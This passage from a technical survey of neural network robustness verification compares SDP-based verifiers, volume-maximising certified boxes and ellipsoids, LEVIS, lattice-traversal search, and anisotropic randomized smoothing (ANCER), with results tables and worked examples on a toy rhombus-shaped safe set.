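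Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. The product of each network's spectral norms is between 325 and 1,132, and the Lipschitz verifier certified no images for any of them at the chosen radii. "Best earlier" in the table is the original SDP-CROWN, except for CNN-A-Adv, where it is BICCOS, a verifier that uses branch-and-bound and cutting planes. "Attacked images" marks networks trained on adversarial examples.

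| Network | ℓ₂ radius | Attack limit | Best earlier | Affine-image | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, attacked images | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, attacked images (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
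| CIFAR-10, attacked images (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

The abstract reports improvements of "17% to 57.5%", and of 27 to 63.5 per cent with branch-and-bound, which the table shows are percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the 17 points are a relative increase of about half. The branch-and-bound runs were limited to 150 seconds per input image, and they fix the multipliers of the affine image at their initial optimum so that the computationally demanding matrix term is computed only once.

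These results weaken the case for Lipschitz training. CNN-A-Adv has the same architecture as the regularised CNN-A but classifies 70.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 62 per cent. With branch-and-bound, its verified accuracy is 49 per cent at a radius of 32/255, compared with 54 per cent for the regularised network at the smaller radius of 24/255. A verifier that relied on small Lipschitz constants would have certified almost nothing on CNN-A-Adv.

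But the five networks are small. They use either the ConvSmall architecture on MNIST, with 5,598 neurons, or CNN-A on CIFAR-10, with 9,326. Both architectures were already too large for BM-Full, and the new comparison includes no full SDP method. The experiments also apply the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. How much it would help in deeper layers, or on a large network without regularisation, remains untested.

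On the nine regularised networks, including the one with 65,546 neurons, both versions of SDP-CROWN use the same propagated balls. The new version still certifies 2 to 11.5 percentage points more of the images, mainly because it optimises the slopes. On the largest network it certifies 66.5 per cent of images in 7.7 seconds per image, and 70.5 per cent with branch-and-bound. That leaves 4 of the 200 images with neither a proof nor a successful attack, down from 18. The times are not comparable with those from 2025 because the newer experiments ran on faster graphics cards, on which the original SDP-CROWN took 39 seconds instead of 73.

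The new attacks also cast doubt on the result for BM-Full. On the fully connected MNIST network, they lower the attack limit from 54 to 50.5 per cent, which is below the 53 per cent that BM-Full certified at the same radius. Unless the two papers used different images or weights, at least five of BM-Full's certificates must be wrong.

The implementation supports only ReLU networks. The theorem extends to input sets defined by other norms, but the experiments cover only the Euclidean norm. Chiu and colleagues think the enclosures could be tightened by combining the weights of several layers, since errors currently carry over from each layer to the next.

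### Making the SDP itself cheaper

Other researchers keep the full SDP and try to solve it faster. *(DNN)^2* (2026) uses doubly non-negative relaxations, which require the matrix variable to have no negative entries as well as no negative eigenvalues. This makes the relaxation tighter, because ReLU outputs and their products are never negative. To save time, the paper applies the Burer–Monteiro method, which writes the matrix as RRᵀ, where R has only a few columns. Such a product never has a negative eigenvalue, so the solver can drop that condition. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver's value needs a separate check before it counts as a lower bound.

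Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, reduce the number of SDPs instead. The direct test of the margins needs up to 99 programs per image for the CIFAR-100 dataset with its 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues put all the wrong classes into one program by adding a variable βⱼ for each and minimising

fᵢ(x) − Σ over j ≠ i of βⱼfⱼ(x),

where exactly one βⱼ is 1 and the others are 0. The minimum is then the lowest margin over all the wrong classes. The condition that βⱼ is 0 or 1 is the quadratic equation βⱼ² = βⱼ, so it fits into an SDP relaxation like the ReLU constraints.

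They also remove every unit that is on throughout the input region, since its output is just an affine function of earlier units. This shrinks the matrices and often cuts the solving time by more than half. But the program stores products only for units in neighbouring layers, and removing a unit creates products between layers farther apart. Linear bounds have to replace these products, which loosens the relaxation.

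The results depend on the network. The experiments use ℓ∞ boxes. The table gives the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the time per image on a 64-core processor. Both per-class methods divide the matrix by layers, and the slower one adds further constraints.

| Network | All classes together | Per class, extra constraints | Per class, layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
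| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 units | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 units | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | one image timed (92,776 s) | one image timed (72,136 s) |

With ten classes, the combined program is slower than the simpler per-class method on both networks and certifies more images on only one. With 100 classes, it is more than 30 times faster than either competing method, though each of those was timed on only one image. The CIFAR-100 network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly, so Boyer and colleagues have shown that the program can handle 100 classes, but not yet on an accurate classifier. The program takes about 35 minutes per image, which is much slower than bound propagation.

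## How is the volume of a certified region maximised, and what does the volume show?

A verifier such as SDP-CROWN checks a region that the user has chosen in advance. To find the largest safe region, a program must also adjust the region's shape or position, and it needs a measure for comparing safe regions. The usual measure is volume. Maximising it extends the region in directions where the network tolerates change, including those that don't affect the worst-case radius. But for an image with thousands of pixels, the volume can grow by an enormous factor while the region narrows in the directions an attacker would use.

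### One budget for each feature

Liu and colleagues give each input feature j its own budget εⱼ, the largest change allowed to that feature. The region is the box

S(ε) = { x + (ε₁v₁, …, εₙvₙ) : |vⱼ| ≤ 1 for every j },

and its volume is proportional to the product of the budgets. If the vector v ranges over the unit ball instead, the same formula gives an axis-aligned ellipsoid with semi-axes εⱼ, but the experiments use boxes. The program is

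minimise −Σ log εⱼ subject to fᵢ(y) − fₖ(y) ≥ δ for every y in S(ε) and every wrong class k,

where i is the predicted class and δ a small positive constant. Taking logarithms makes the objective convex and keeps the numbers manageable. The product of 784 budgets of 0.03 is about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁴, which a computer would round to zero.

When the margin is a linear function, one can solve the program by hand. Suppose that the margin is m at x and changes by wⱼ for each unit of feature j. Its lowest value in the box is m − Σ|wⱼ|εⱼ. The terms |wⱼ|εⱼ can add up to at most m, and a product of positive terms with a fixed sum is largest when all the terms are equal, so

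εⱼ = m / (n|wⱼ|).

In the largest box, each feature uses an equal share of the margin. For the example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4, the lowest margin on a box around the origin has the same form, with |w₁| = 1 and |w₂| = 1/4. The formula gives half-widths of 0.5 and 2, which define the largest rectangle inside the rhombus where g(x) ≥ 0. If the half-widths had to be equal, each would be m/Σ|wⱼ| = 0.8.

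For a deep network, the lowest margin in a box is too hard to compute exactly, so Liu and colleagues use bound propagation. They enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on its preactivation. They also compute plain interval bounds and keep the tighter of the two results, since interval bounds sometimes do better in shallow or narrow networks.

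Tighter bounds can certify a much larger volume. In the example, interval bounds alone give a lowest margin of 1 − 2a − b/2 for half-widths a and b, and the largest box they can certify has an area of 1. The parallel lines give 1 − a − b/4, which is exact, and certify a box with an area of 4. The looser bounds halve each side of the box, and halving the side for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit would divide the volume by 2⁷⁸⁴.

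### The augmented Lagrangian method

The bounds are differentiable functions of the budgets, so gradient descent can improve all the budgets together. For each wrong class k, let vₖ be the lower bound on the predicted class's score, minus the upper bound on class k's score, minus δ. The certificate holds if every vₖ is at least zero. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the predicted class's lowest score and class k's highest score may come from different inputs.

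The augmented Lagrangian method turns these conditions into terms of the objective. It introduces a number yₖ ≥ 0 for each wrong class, asks that vₖ = yₖ, and minimises

−Σ log εⱼ + Σ λₖ(vₖ − yₖ) + (ρ/2) Σ (vₖ − yₖ)².

For given budgets, the best yₖ is max(0, vₖ + λₖ/ρ), so gradient descent is needed only for the budgets. After each round, the program replaces λₖ with λₖ + ρ(vₖ − yₖ). If the box is too large for class k, vₖ is negative and yₖ is zero, so λₖ falls and the same violation incurs a larger penalty in the next round. With the squared penalty alone, ρ would have to grow without limit to enforce the conditions exactly, and a large ρ makes gradient descent unstable.

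In the example, λ settles at −2. Slightly lengthening the half-width a = 0.5 increases log a at a rate of 1/a = 2. It also uses up margin at a rate of 1, and multiplying by |λ| = 2 gives a penalty of 2. For b = 2, the gain is 1/2 and the penalty is 2 · 1/4 = 1/2. The gain equals the penalty in both cases, so neither change helps.

If the solver stops slightly outside the permitted set, the program shrinks all the budgets by 1 per cent at a time until the bounds show that every vₖ is at least zero. The final box is therefore valid even if the optimisation goes badly, but it may be much smaller than the largest valid box. Gradient descent can also end in a local optimum, because the constraints are generally not convex in the budgets.

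### Ordinary and robust networks

Liu and colleagues compared these boxes with the best uniform ones, using the same bounds for both. They trained each network once normally and once on images that a PGD attack had changed by up to 0.1 per pixel. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 0.1 is 5 per cent of the range. The table gives the average uniform budget, the average geometric mean of the non-uniform budgets, and the ratio of the two. SVHN is a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers, with 3,072 values per image. All the networks have three hidden layers.

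| Network | Ordinary: uniform | Non-uniform | Ratio | Attacked images: uniform | Non-uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layers of 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| MNIST, layers of 300 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, layers of 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, layers of 1,024 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
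| SVHN, layers of 1,024 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Non-uniform boxes are larger in every case, and the advantage is greater for the networks trained on attacked images. On the smallest MNIST network, that training multiplies the uniform budget by 2.3 and the non-uniform one by 4.8. The uniform budget therefore reflects only about half of the improvement, at least on this scale. For a 784-pixel image, even the smallest of the MNIST ratios, 1.13, means a box with about 10⁴¹ times the volume.

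For a linear margin, the ratio equals the arithmetic mean of the sensitivities |wⱼ| divided by their geometric mean, which is 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 in the example. The ratio is 1 when the network is equally sensitive to every feature and rises as the sensitivities become more unequal. It doesn't measure how robust the network is. The ordinary SVHN network has a higher ratio than any of the MNIST networks but the smallest certified budgets in the table. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on attacked images leads a network to rely on fewer features, which is consistent with interpreting the ratio as a measure of how unequal the sensitivities are.

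The individual budgets support that conclusion. For one MNIST image, some budgets of the robust network with 300-unit layers reached 0.4, four times the 0.1 used in training. The geometric mean of the individual budgets was 0.1462, while the uniform budget was only 0.0568. These larger budgets don't mean that every pixel can change by 0.1 at once. If every budget in the box were above 0.1, a uniform box with a budget of 0.1 would fit inside it and also be safe, but the uniform budget was smaller than that.

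Liu and colleagues also displayed the budgets as images for a network that distinguishes 1s from 7s. The budgets looked like noise after ordinary training, but after training on attacked images they were small around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share. That network therefore tolerates little change where the digits differ.

The budgets also have a similar pattern from one image to the next. For the networks with layers of 300, the cosine similarity between the budget vectors of two test images averaged 0.977 with ordinary training and 0.996 with training on attacked images. The lowest values for any pair were 0.504 and 0.910. Random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 would average about 0.75. But vectors whose entries are nearly equal always have a cosine similarity close to 1, so the high average for the ordinary network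 may only reflect its fairly even budgets. The robust network's average is more informative because its budgets are much less even. If the pattern carries over to new images, a program can use it as a starting shape and only has to find the scale.

Differences between networks in the table may partly reflect the verifier. Among the robust MNIST networks, the certified budgets fall as the layers get wider, although all three networks classify between 98 and 99 per cent of test images correctly. Wider layers may make the predictions more fragile or the bounds looser. The certified volume can't show which, because it is only a lower limit on the volume of the largest safe box.

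All these boxes have sides parallel to the pixel axes. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rotating them with an orthogonal matrix, which would let a region be long in a direction that changes several pixels together. For an MNIST digit, the matrix has 784² entries, or about 615,000.

### Moving the centre

A box or ball centred at the input can grow only until it reaches the nearest unsafe point, even if there is plenty of room on the other side. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the centre move too. Its target is the "verifiable space", the set of all inputs whose outputs meet a given condition, such as a positive margin.

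The method starts at a centre c and finds the nearest input that violates the condition:

minimise ‖x′ − c‖ subject to f(x′) ≤ 0,

where f is the margin and the constraints also describe the network. A mixed-integer program (MIP) can solve this exactly. It ties the preactivation z and output y of each ReLU to the unit's 0–1 variable a with the inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ma, y ≤ z + M(1 − a),

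where M is a number larger than any preactivation. If a = 1 they force y = z, and if a = 0 they force y = 0. The distance to the solution is the radius of the largest safe ball around c.

LEVIS then searches for unsafe points in other directions. It adds the constraint x′ = c + tφ, with t > 0, to the same program, which then finds the first violation along the ray from c in direction φ. The user sets the angle between φ and the line from the nearest unsafe point through c. The LEVIS-α variant collects pairs of such points, moves the centre to their average, and repeats until the radius stops changing. The final ball touches the boundary of the safe set in at least two places.

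In the example, the largest safe ball centred at (0.2, 0.4) has radius 0.679 and touches the boundary at (0.859, 0.565). The ray from the centre in the opposite direction leaves the rhombus at (−0.973, 0.107). The midpoint of these two boundary points is (−0.057, 0.336), and the largest safe ball centred there has radius 0.833. Moving the centre once has increased the ball's area by half, and the new ball still contains the original input.

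But the largest ball doesn't always contain the input. In the rhombus, the largest ball has its centre at the origin and a radius of 0.970, so it leaves out the safe input (0, 3.5). The ball is still a correct certificate for the inputs inside it, but it doesn't certify that one. This matters to someone who wants a certificate for a particular photograph, because the region has to contain it. It matters less in the application Chehade and colleagues have in mind, neural networks that control inverters in electricity grids, where an operator wants to know which operating conditions are safe and no single input is special.

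### A faster solver with a weaker guarantee

The MIP needs a 0–1 variable for every hidden unit, which limits it to small networks. For larger ones, Chehade and colleagues write each preactivation as z = p − q and the output as y = p, with p and q at least zero and their product at most 10⁻⁵. This keeps q close to zero when a unit is on and p close to zero when it is off. All the variables are continuous, so a general nonlinear solver can handle the problem. If p and q are both zero, the unit's state is unclear. A second, much smaller MIP sets the states of these units and keeps the nonlinear solver's states for the rest.

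In the experiments, this was up to six times faster, with an error of at most 0.004. However, the small MIP covers only inputs that agree with the states already fixed. If a nearer unsafe input has a different activation pattern, the program excludes it and returns a radius that is too large.

The example shows how this can happen. The unsafe input at distance 0.679 from (0.2, 0.4) lies in the first quadrant. The nearest point on the boundary in the second quadrant is at distance 1.067, and a solver that starts there can stay there, because every unsafe input close by is farther from the centre. With those states fixed, the reported ball would have a radius of 1.067 and would include unsafe inputs. Chehade and colleagues claim optimality only if the states stay the same throughout the ball, which is a strong requirement given how small the linear pieces around most images are. A loose relaxation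 only makes the certified region too small, but an error here makes it too large, so a sound verifier must check the faster result before it counts as a certificate.

### Joining several balls

If the prediction stays the same on each of several regions, it stays the same on their union. The second variant, LEVIS-β, uses this to cover the safe set with many balls. Unlike a single ellipsoid, a union of balls can follow a safe set that bends or has separate parts. In the cross-shaped safe set of h(x) = 1 − min(|x₁|, |x₂|), an ellipse can stretch along only one arm, while a row of circles along each arm covers both.

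Chehade and colleagues describe the aim as capturing the whole safe set. If the set has flat sides, finitely many Euclidean balls can only approximate it, because a ball inside the set can touch each flat side at only one point.

The number of balls needed is a more serious obstacle. An ellipsoid with semi-axis 1 along half of its n coordinates and 4 along the rest has 2ⁿ times the volume of the largest ball inside it, so covering a safe set of that shape takes at least 2ⁿ balls. That is at least four balls for two inputs and more than 10²³⁵ for an MNIST digit. Joining balls is therefore a realistic way to map a safe set when the network has few inputs, but for images it can add only a small part of the volume that a stretched region would cover.

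### Why the largest box is out of reach

*Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) studies boxes that contain the input x but need not be centred on it. Ordered by containment, these boxes form a lattice, meaning that any two have a largest box inside both, their intersection, and a smallest box around both. The algorithm moves through the lattice by enlarging or shrinking a box and using an exact verifier to check whether the new one is safe. This avoids the imprecision of convex relaxations, but each step requires an exact verification.

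The search ends at a maximal box, one that no other safe box contains, but its volume may still be small. In the rhombus, a box with half-widths a and b is maximal whenever a + b/4 = 1. This includes the square of half-width 0.8, the box with half-widths 0.5 and 2, and a sliver with half-widths 0.99 and 0.04, whose area is only 0.16. A search that lengthens one side as far as possible before trying the next ends in such a sliver.

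The paper also studies complete certifications, boxes that contain the whole safe set, so that every input outside the box has a different label. "Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier. For the rhombus, the smallest such box has half-widths 1 and 4. Papamichail and colleagues show that finding the smallest box around the safe set takes only a polynomial number of calls to the verifier, whereas finding the best box inside the set is intractable.

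The difference arises because one can place each face of the outer box separately, by checking whether any input with the original label lies beyond it. The intersection of two valid outer boxes is also valid, so there is a single smallest one. Inner boxes don't combine this way, because the smallest box around two safe boxes may contain unsafe inputs. Lengthening one side of an inner box may also require shortening others.

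A simple case shows how many boxes an algorithm may have to check. Suppose that each of n features can have a short or a long side, and that a box is safe if at most half of its sides are long. Suppose also that the only other safe box has one more long side, which gives it the largest volume. Checking other boxes gives no hint of which one it is, so in the worst case an algorithm has to check every box with that number of long sides. There are 167,960 such boxes for 20 features, and more than 10²³⁴ for 784.

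A faster verifier doesn't help, because the problem is the number of queries. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, prove a result of this kind, which rules out volume-optimal algorithms based on a verifier even if the verifier's running time isn't counted. Every box returned by Liu and colleagues' method is still valid, and they never claimed that it finds the largest safe box.

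Restricting the search to boxes with equal sides removes the difficulty. If such a box is safe, so is every smaller one, which lets the program halve the range of possible sizes with each call. Papamichail and colleagues' algorithms for this case therefore need only a logarithmic number of calls.

For general boxes, a measure called the apothem replaces volume. In a regular polygon, the apothem is the distance from the centre to the middle of a side, so the name suggests a measure that depends on the nearest face of the box. The number of calls needed to find an apothem-optimal box grows only linearly with the diameter of the input domain. The same measure gives an outer box, which limits how large any safe box can be.

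They implemented both approaches in a system called ParallelepipedoNN and tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In what they call a preliminary comparison with existing work, the shortest edge of their boxes was at least twice as long. Part of this improvement may come from the change of objective. In the rhombus, the box with the largest area has a shortest edge of 1, while the box with the longest shortest edge is the square, with edges of 1.6. This gain doesn't require a better verifier, and it reduces the area from 4 to 2.56. The comparison therefore suggests that the new boxes protect better in the worst direction, but it doesn't show that they cover more inputs.

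### Which region is best in the example?

The largest regions of four shapes around the origin of the rhombus compare as follows.

| Shape | Reach along x₁ | Reach along x₂ | Area | Share of the rhombus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.56 | 32% |
| Ball | 0.970 | 0.970 | 2.96 | 37% |
| Box | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Ellipse | 0.707 | 2.828 | 6.28 | 79% |

The ellipse has more than twice the area of the ball, but it extends only 0.707 along x₁, while the ball extends 0.970 in every direction. Only the ball therefore certifies the prediction against an attacker who can move the input by up to 0.9 in any direction. If the attacker can instead change only x₂, but by up to 2.5, the change can exceed the ball's radius, and only the ellipse certifies the prediction.

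The two regions that maximise volume with unequal axes, the box and the ellipse, both reach less far along x₁ than their uniform counterparts. The same happens beyond the rhombus, for any linear margin to which the network's features contribute unequally. The largest-volume box then gives feature j a budget of m/(n|wⱼ|), which is smaller than the uniform budget whenever the network is more sensitive to j than to the average feature. The smaller budgets therefore belong to the features that an attacker would change first. Liu and colleagues observed the same effect on networks with two inputs, where their boxes had larger areas but were not always longer on both sides.

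### What volume adds to a radius

The main argument for volume is that a worst-case radius discards most of what a verifier could find out. Two networks can have the same radius of 0.97, one because it tolerates very little change in any direction and the other because it is sensitive to a single feature, and volume distinguishes between them. Maximising volume also extends the region in every direction where it can still grow, and the resulting budgets can show which parts of an image a network relies on, as they did for the ones and sevens. The budgets are more useful for this than the volume, which combines all 784 of them into one number.

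Volume comparisons also don't depend on units. Suppose that x₂ in the example is a length and that we measure it in a unit four times as large, which divides every value of x₂ by four. The rhombus becomes a square standing on its corner. The largest ball in the new coordinates has radius 0.707, and in the old coordinates it is the largest ellipse. Changing the units can therefore change which region is the largest ball, but not which is the largest ellipse, because it multiplies all volumes by the same factor. This is an advantage when the features are voltages, currents and temperatures, but it matters less for images, whose pixels already share a scale.

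If the solver finds the true maximum volume, no other certified region of the same shape can strictly contain the region it returns, because the containing region would have a larger volume.

### What volume hides in high dimensions

With 3,072 inputs, volume is almost insensitive to any single direction. Halving one semi-axis of an ellipsoid halves its volume, but lengthening each of the others by 0.023 per cent restores it. Even cutting ten semi-axes to a tenth of their length can be offset by lengthening the rest by 0.75 per cent. The volume would be unchanged, but the distance from the centre to the nearest point outside the ellipsoid would fall to a tenth of what it was. Volume can therefore fail to reflect the change that matters most, since an adversary needs only one unsafe direction.

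The volume also overstates small improvements, since a 1 per cent increase in the proxy radius multiplies the volume by trillions. Reporting the proxy radius or the geometric mean of the budgets avoids such large numbers, but these measures are no more sensitive to a direction in which the region is narrow, because they rank regions in the same order as the volume.

A feature that the network ignores distorts the measure further. Its sensitivity wⱼ is zero, so its budget and the volume can grow without limit. Adding a border of unused pixels to every image would therefore raise the volume while leaving the network just as vulnerable. One can limit each budget to the pixel's valid range, but an ignored pixel then still contributes the maximum. The boxes of Liu and colleagues have no such limit. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black, the lowest permitted value, so half of the interval around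 each black pixel's value covers values that no image can have. This inflates the volumes, but it cancels out in the comparison between uniform and non-uniform boxes because both are symmetric around each pixel's value.

Even a certified box with a geometric mean budget of 0.1678, the highest in the table, fills at most about 10⁻⁶⁰⁸ of the space of all images. If every perturbation in some fixed neighbourhood is equally likely, the safe share of that neighbourhood is the probability that the prediction holds. Volume has no such direct meaning otherwise, for example when an attacker chooses the perturbation.

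Some objections apply to the size of any certificate, whether radius or volume. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness means for security, argues that this size does not measure how much effort an attack would take, because attackers can use certificates to guide their search. It also points out that certificates exist around manipulated inputs as well as clean ones. A large volume around an image is therefore not evidence that the image is clean.

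### Containment as a stricter test

The containment test of Eiras and colleagues needs no assumption about which perturbations are likely. If region A contains region B, then A protects against every perturbation that B protects against, and a random perturbation is at least as likely to fall inside A as inside B under every distribution. If A leaves out some part of B, a random perturbation is more likely to fall inside B than inside A when its distribution is concentrated on that part.

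It settles only one of the six comparisons between the four shapes in the example. The ellipse contains the whole box, because the box's corners, such as (0.5, 2), lie on the ellipse. The same is true in any number of dimensions for a linear margin, where the largest axis-aligned ellipsoid has semi-axes m/(√n|wⱼ|) and passes through every corner of the largest box. Someone who can compute both has no reason to prefer the box. In the other five comparisons, each region contains inputs that the other does not.

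If two axis-aligned ellipsoids have the same centre, one contains the other exactly when each of its semi-axes is at least as long as the other's along the same axis. An ellipsoid therefore contains a ball with the same centre only if its shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. In thousands of dimensions this rarely happens by chance, because a single short semi-axis out of 3,072 is enough to prevent it. A method can guarantee containment by starting from the certified ball and only lengthening its semi-axes. In the rhombus, no ellipse centred at the origin can improve on the ball this way, because the ball already touches the sides and lengthening either semi-axis would push the ellipse across them.

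When neither region contains the other, a user can keep both certificates. The union of the ball and the ellipse has an area of 6.78, or 85 per cent of the rhombus. It covers both an attacker who can move the input by 0.9 in any direction and one who can change x₂ by 2.5, but the user has to compute two certificates.

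## How does smoothing with random noise certify an ellipsoid?

Every certificate so far comes from analyzing the network's weights, which becomes slow or loose as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions. It replaces the network with a classifier that averages those predictions over random noise, and the noise distribution alone limits how fast the average can change. If the noise is Gaussian with a different scale along each axis, the certified region is an ellipsoid. The proof assumes the same noise distribution at every input in the ellipsoid, but ANCER and similar methods choose a new distribution for each input to make the ellipsoid larger.

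### From average predictions to an ellipsoid

Let f(x) be the vector of class probabilities that a base network assigns to x. The smoothed classifier computes

E[f(x + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ,

and predicts the class with the highest average. Eiras and colleagues derive the certificate from a Lipschitz bound on this average.

Let p(x) be the average for one class c, let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, which turns a probability into a quantile. For any unit vector u, moving x in the direction Σ^(1/2)u changes p at the rate

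uᵀΣ^(1/2)∇p(x) = E[f_c(x + Σ^(1/2)s) · uᵀs],

where s is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The values of f_c lie between 0 and 1 and average p. Under these conditions the right-hand side is largest when f_c is 1 wherever uᵀs is above −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the two factors cancel, and Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1. A perturbation δ can therefore change Φ⁻¹(p) by at most √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

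In the worst case, δ lowers the quantile of the leading class A and raises that of the runner-up B by this full amount. The prediction is therefore stable as long as

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < r, with r = ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

This is the interior of an ellipsoid with shape matrix r²Σ. If Σ is diagonal with noise scales σⱼ, the semi-axes are rσⱼ.

Suppose the top two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the noise scales are 0.25 and 1. The quantiles are 1.282 and −1.282, so r is 1.282. The ellipse has semi-axes 0.320 and 1.282 and a proxy radius of 0.641. The largest ball inside it has radius 0.320.

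These probabilities alone aren't enough to certify a larger ellipse. If the base network's decision boundary is a straight line, the quantiles change at exactly the maximum rate in one direction, and the ellipse touches the line.

### Sampling and its confidence level

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly for a deep network, so a program must estimate it. Eiras and colleagues use the procedure Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019 for round noise. The program adds noise to 100 copies of the input and takes the network's most frequent answer as the candidate class. It then runs the network on 100,000 new noisy copies, counts the votes for the candidate, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. The other classes share the remaining probability, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and r can be set to Φ⁻¹(p_A), using the lower bound for p_A. If the lower bound is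 not above one half, the program abstains.

If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower bound is about 0.897, and r is 1.265 instead of the 1.282 that a probability of exactly 0.9 would give. The bound exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1 per cent of runs, so on average up to ten of the certificates for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could rest on a bound that is too high.

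The number of copies also limits the size of the region. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives r = 3.81. Reaching r = 5 would take about 24 million copies.

### The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier

For the example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4, with noise scales of 0.25 and 1, about 99.07 per cent of the noisy copies of the origin fall inside the rhombus of safe inputs. This gives r = 2.352 and an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.588 and 2.352. This ellipse is smaller than the largest one in the rhombus because it has to be valid for every base network with the same probability at the origin.

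At (0, 3.9), only 28 per cent of the noisy copies fall inside the rhombus, so the smoothed classifier predicts B although g predicts A. A certificate for the smoothed classifier therefore doesn't apply to the original network. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction. But the proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture. Eiras and colleagues certified predictions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, a dataset whose photographs are far larger than CIFAR-10's.

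### Maximising the volume for each input

A single ellipsoid shape for all inputs works badly. Eiras and colleagues averaged the noise scales that ANCER had chosen for different CIFAR-10 images and then used the average everywhere. The average certified radius was 0.329, compared with 0.565 for ordinary round noise and 0.871 for ANCER's individual choices. (The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shape from that of the total amount of noise.)

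ANCER therefore optimises the noise scales for each input. Ideally it would solve

maximise r · (σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σₙ)^(1/n) subject to r · min σⱼ ≥ r₀,

where r₀ is the largest radius that round noise can certify. The objective is the proxy radius, and the constraint makes the ellipsoid contain the ball of radius r₀. The scales also affect r, because more noise changes the class probabilities.

ANCER first finds the best single noise scale for the input, using an earlier method by Alfarra and colleagues, and sets all n scales to that value. It then estimates r from 100 noisy copies. Each copy adds σⱼsⱼ to coordinate j of x, where sⱼ is standard normal noise, so the program can differentiate the estimate with respect to the σⱼ. A gradient step raises the sum of the proxy radius and a multiple of r · min σⱼ, and ANCER resets any scale that has fallen below its starting value. After 100 such steps, it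 fixes the scales and runs the full sampling procedure with new noise, so errors in the small samples don't enter the final estimate of p_A.

The gradient steps encourage the ellipsoid to contain the ball from round noise but don't enforce it. If r falls, every semi-axis rσⱼ can shrink even when no σⱼ decreases. In the experiments, the largest ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid was at least as large as the balls from round noise for 50 to 94 per cent of the images, depending on the network.

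The table gives the 2021 results for networks trained on noisy images. Each accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at the stated ℓ₂ radius, using the best training noise for that radius. Misclassified images count as zero in the average radii.

| Dataset and noise | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | Average radius | Average proxy radius | Time per image |
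|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 86% | 51% | 27% | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, round, per input | 82% | 62% | 39% | 1.117 | 1.117 | 1.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 86% | 77% | 53% | 1.449 | 1.772 | 2.7 s |
| ImageNet, fixed | 70% | 56% | 41% | 1.098 | 1.098 | 109.5 s |
| ImageNet, round, per input | 71% | 59% | 46% | 1.234 | 1.234 | 136.0 s |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70% | 70% | 62% | 1.810 | 1.981 | 147.0 s |

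Although ANCER mainly optimises volume, most of its gain also appears in the ordinary radius. Eiras and colleagues compared ANCER with round noise given the same number of optimisation steps. The smallest noise scales were similar, but r was clearly larger for ANCER, which means the leading class had a higher probability. ANCER's scales tended to be large on background pixels, and for some images the largest was five times the smallest.

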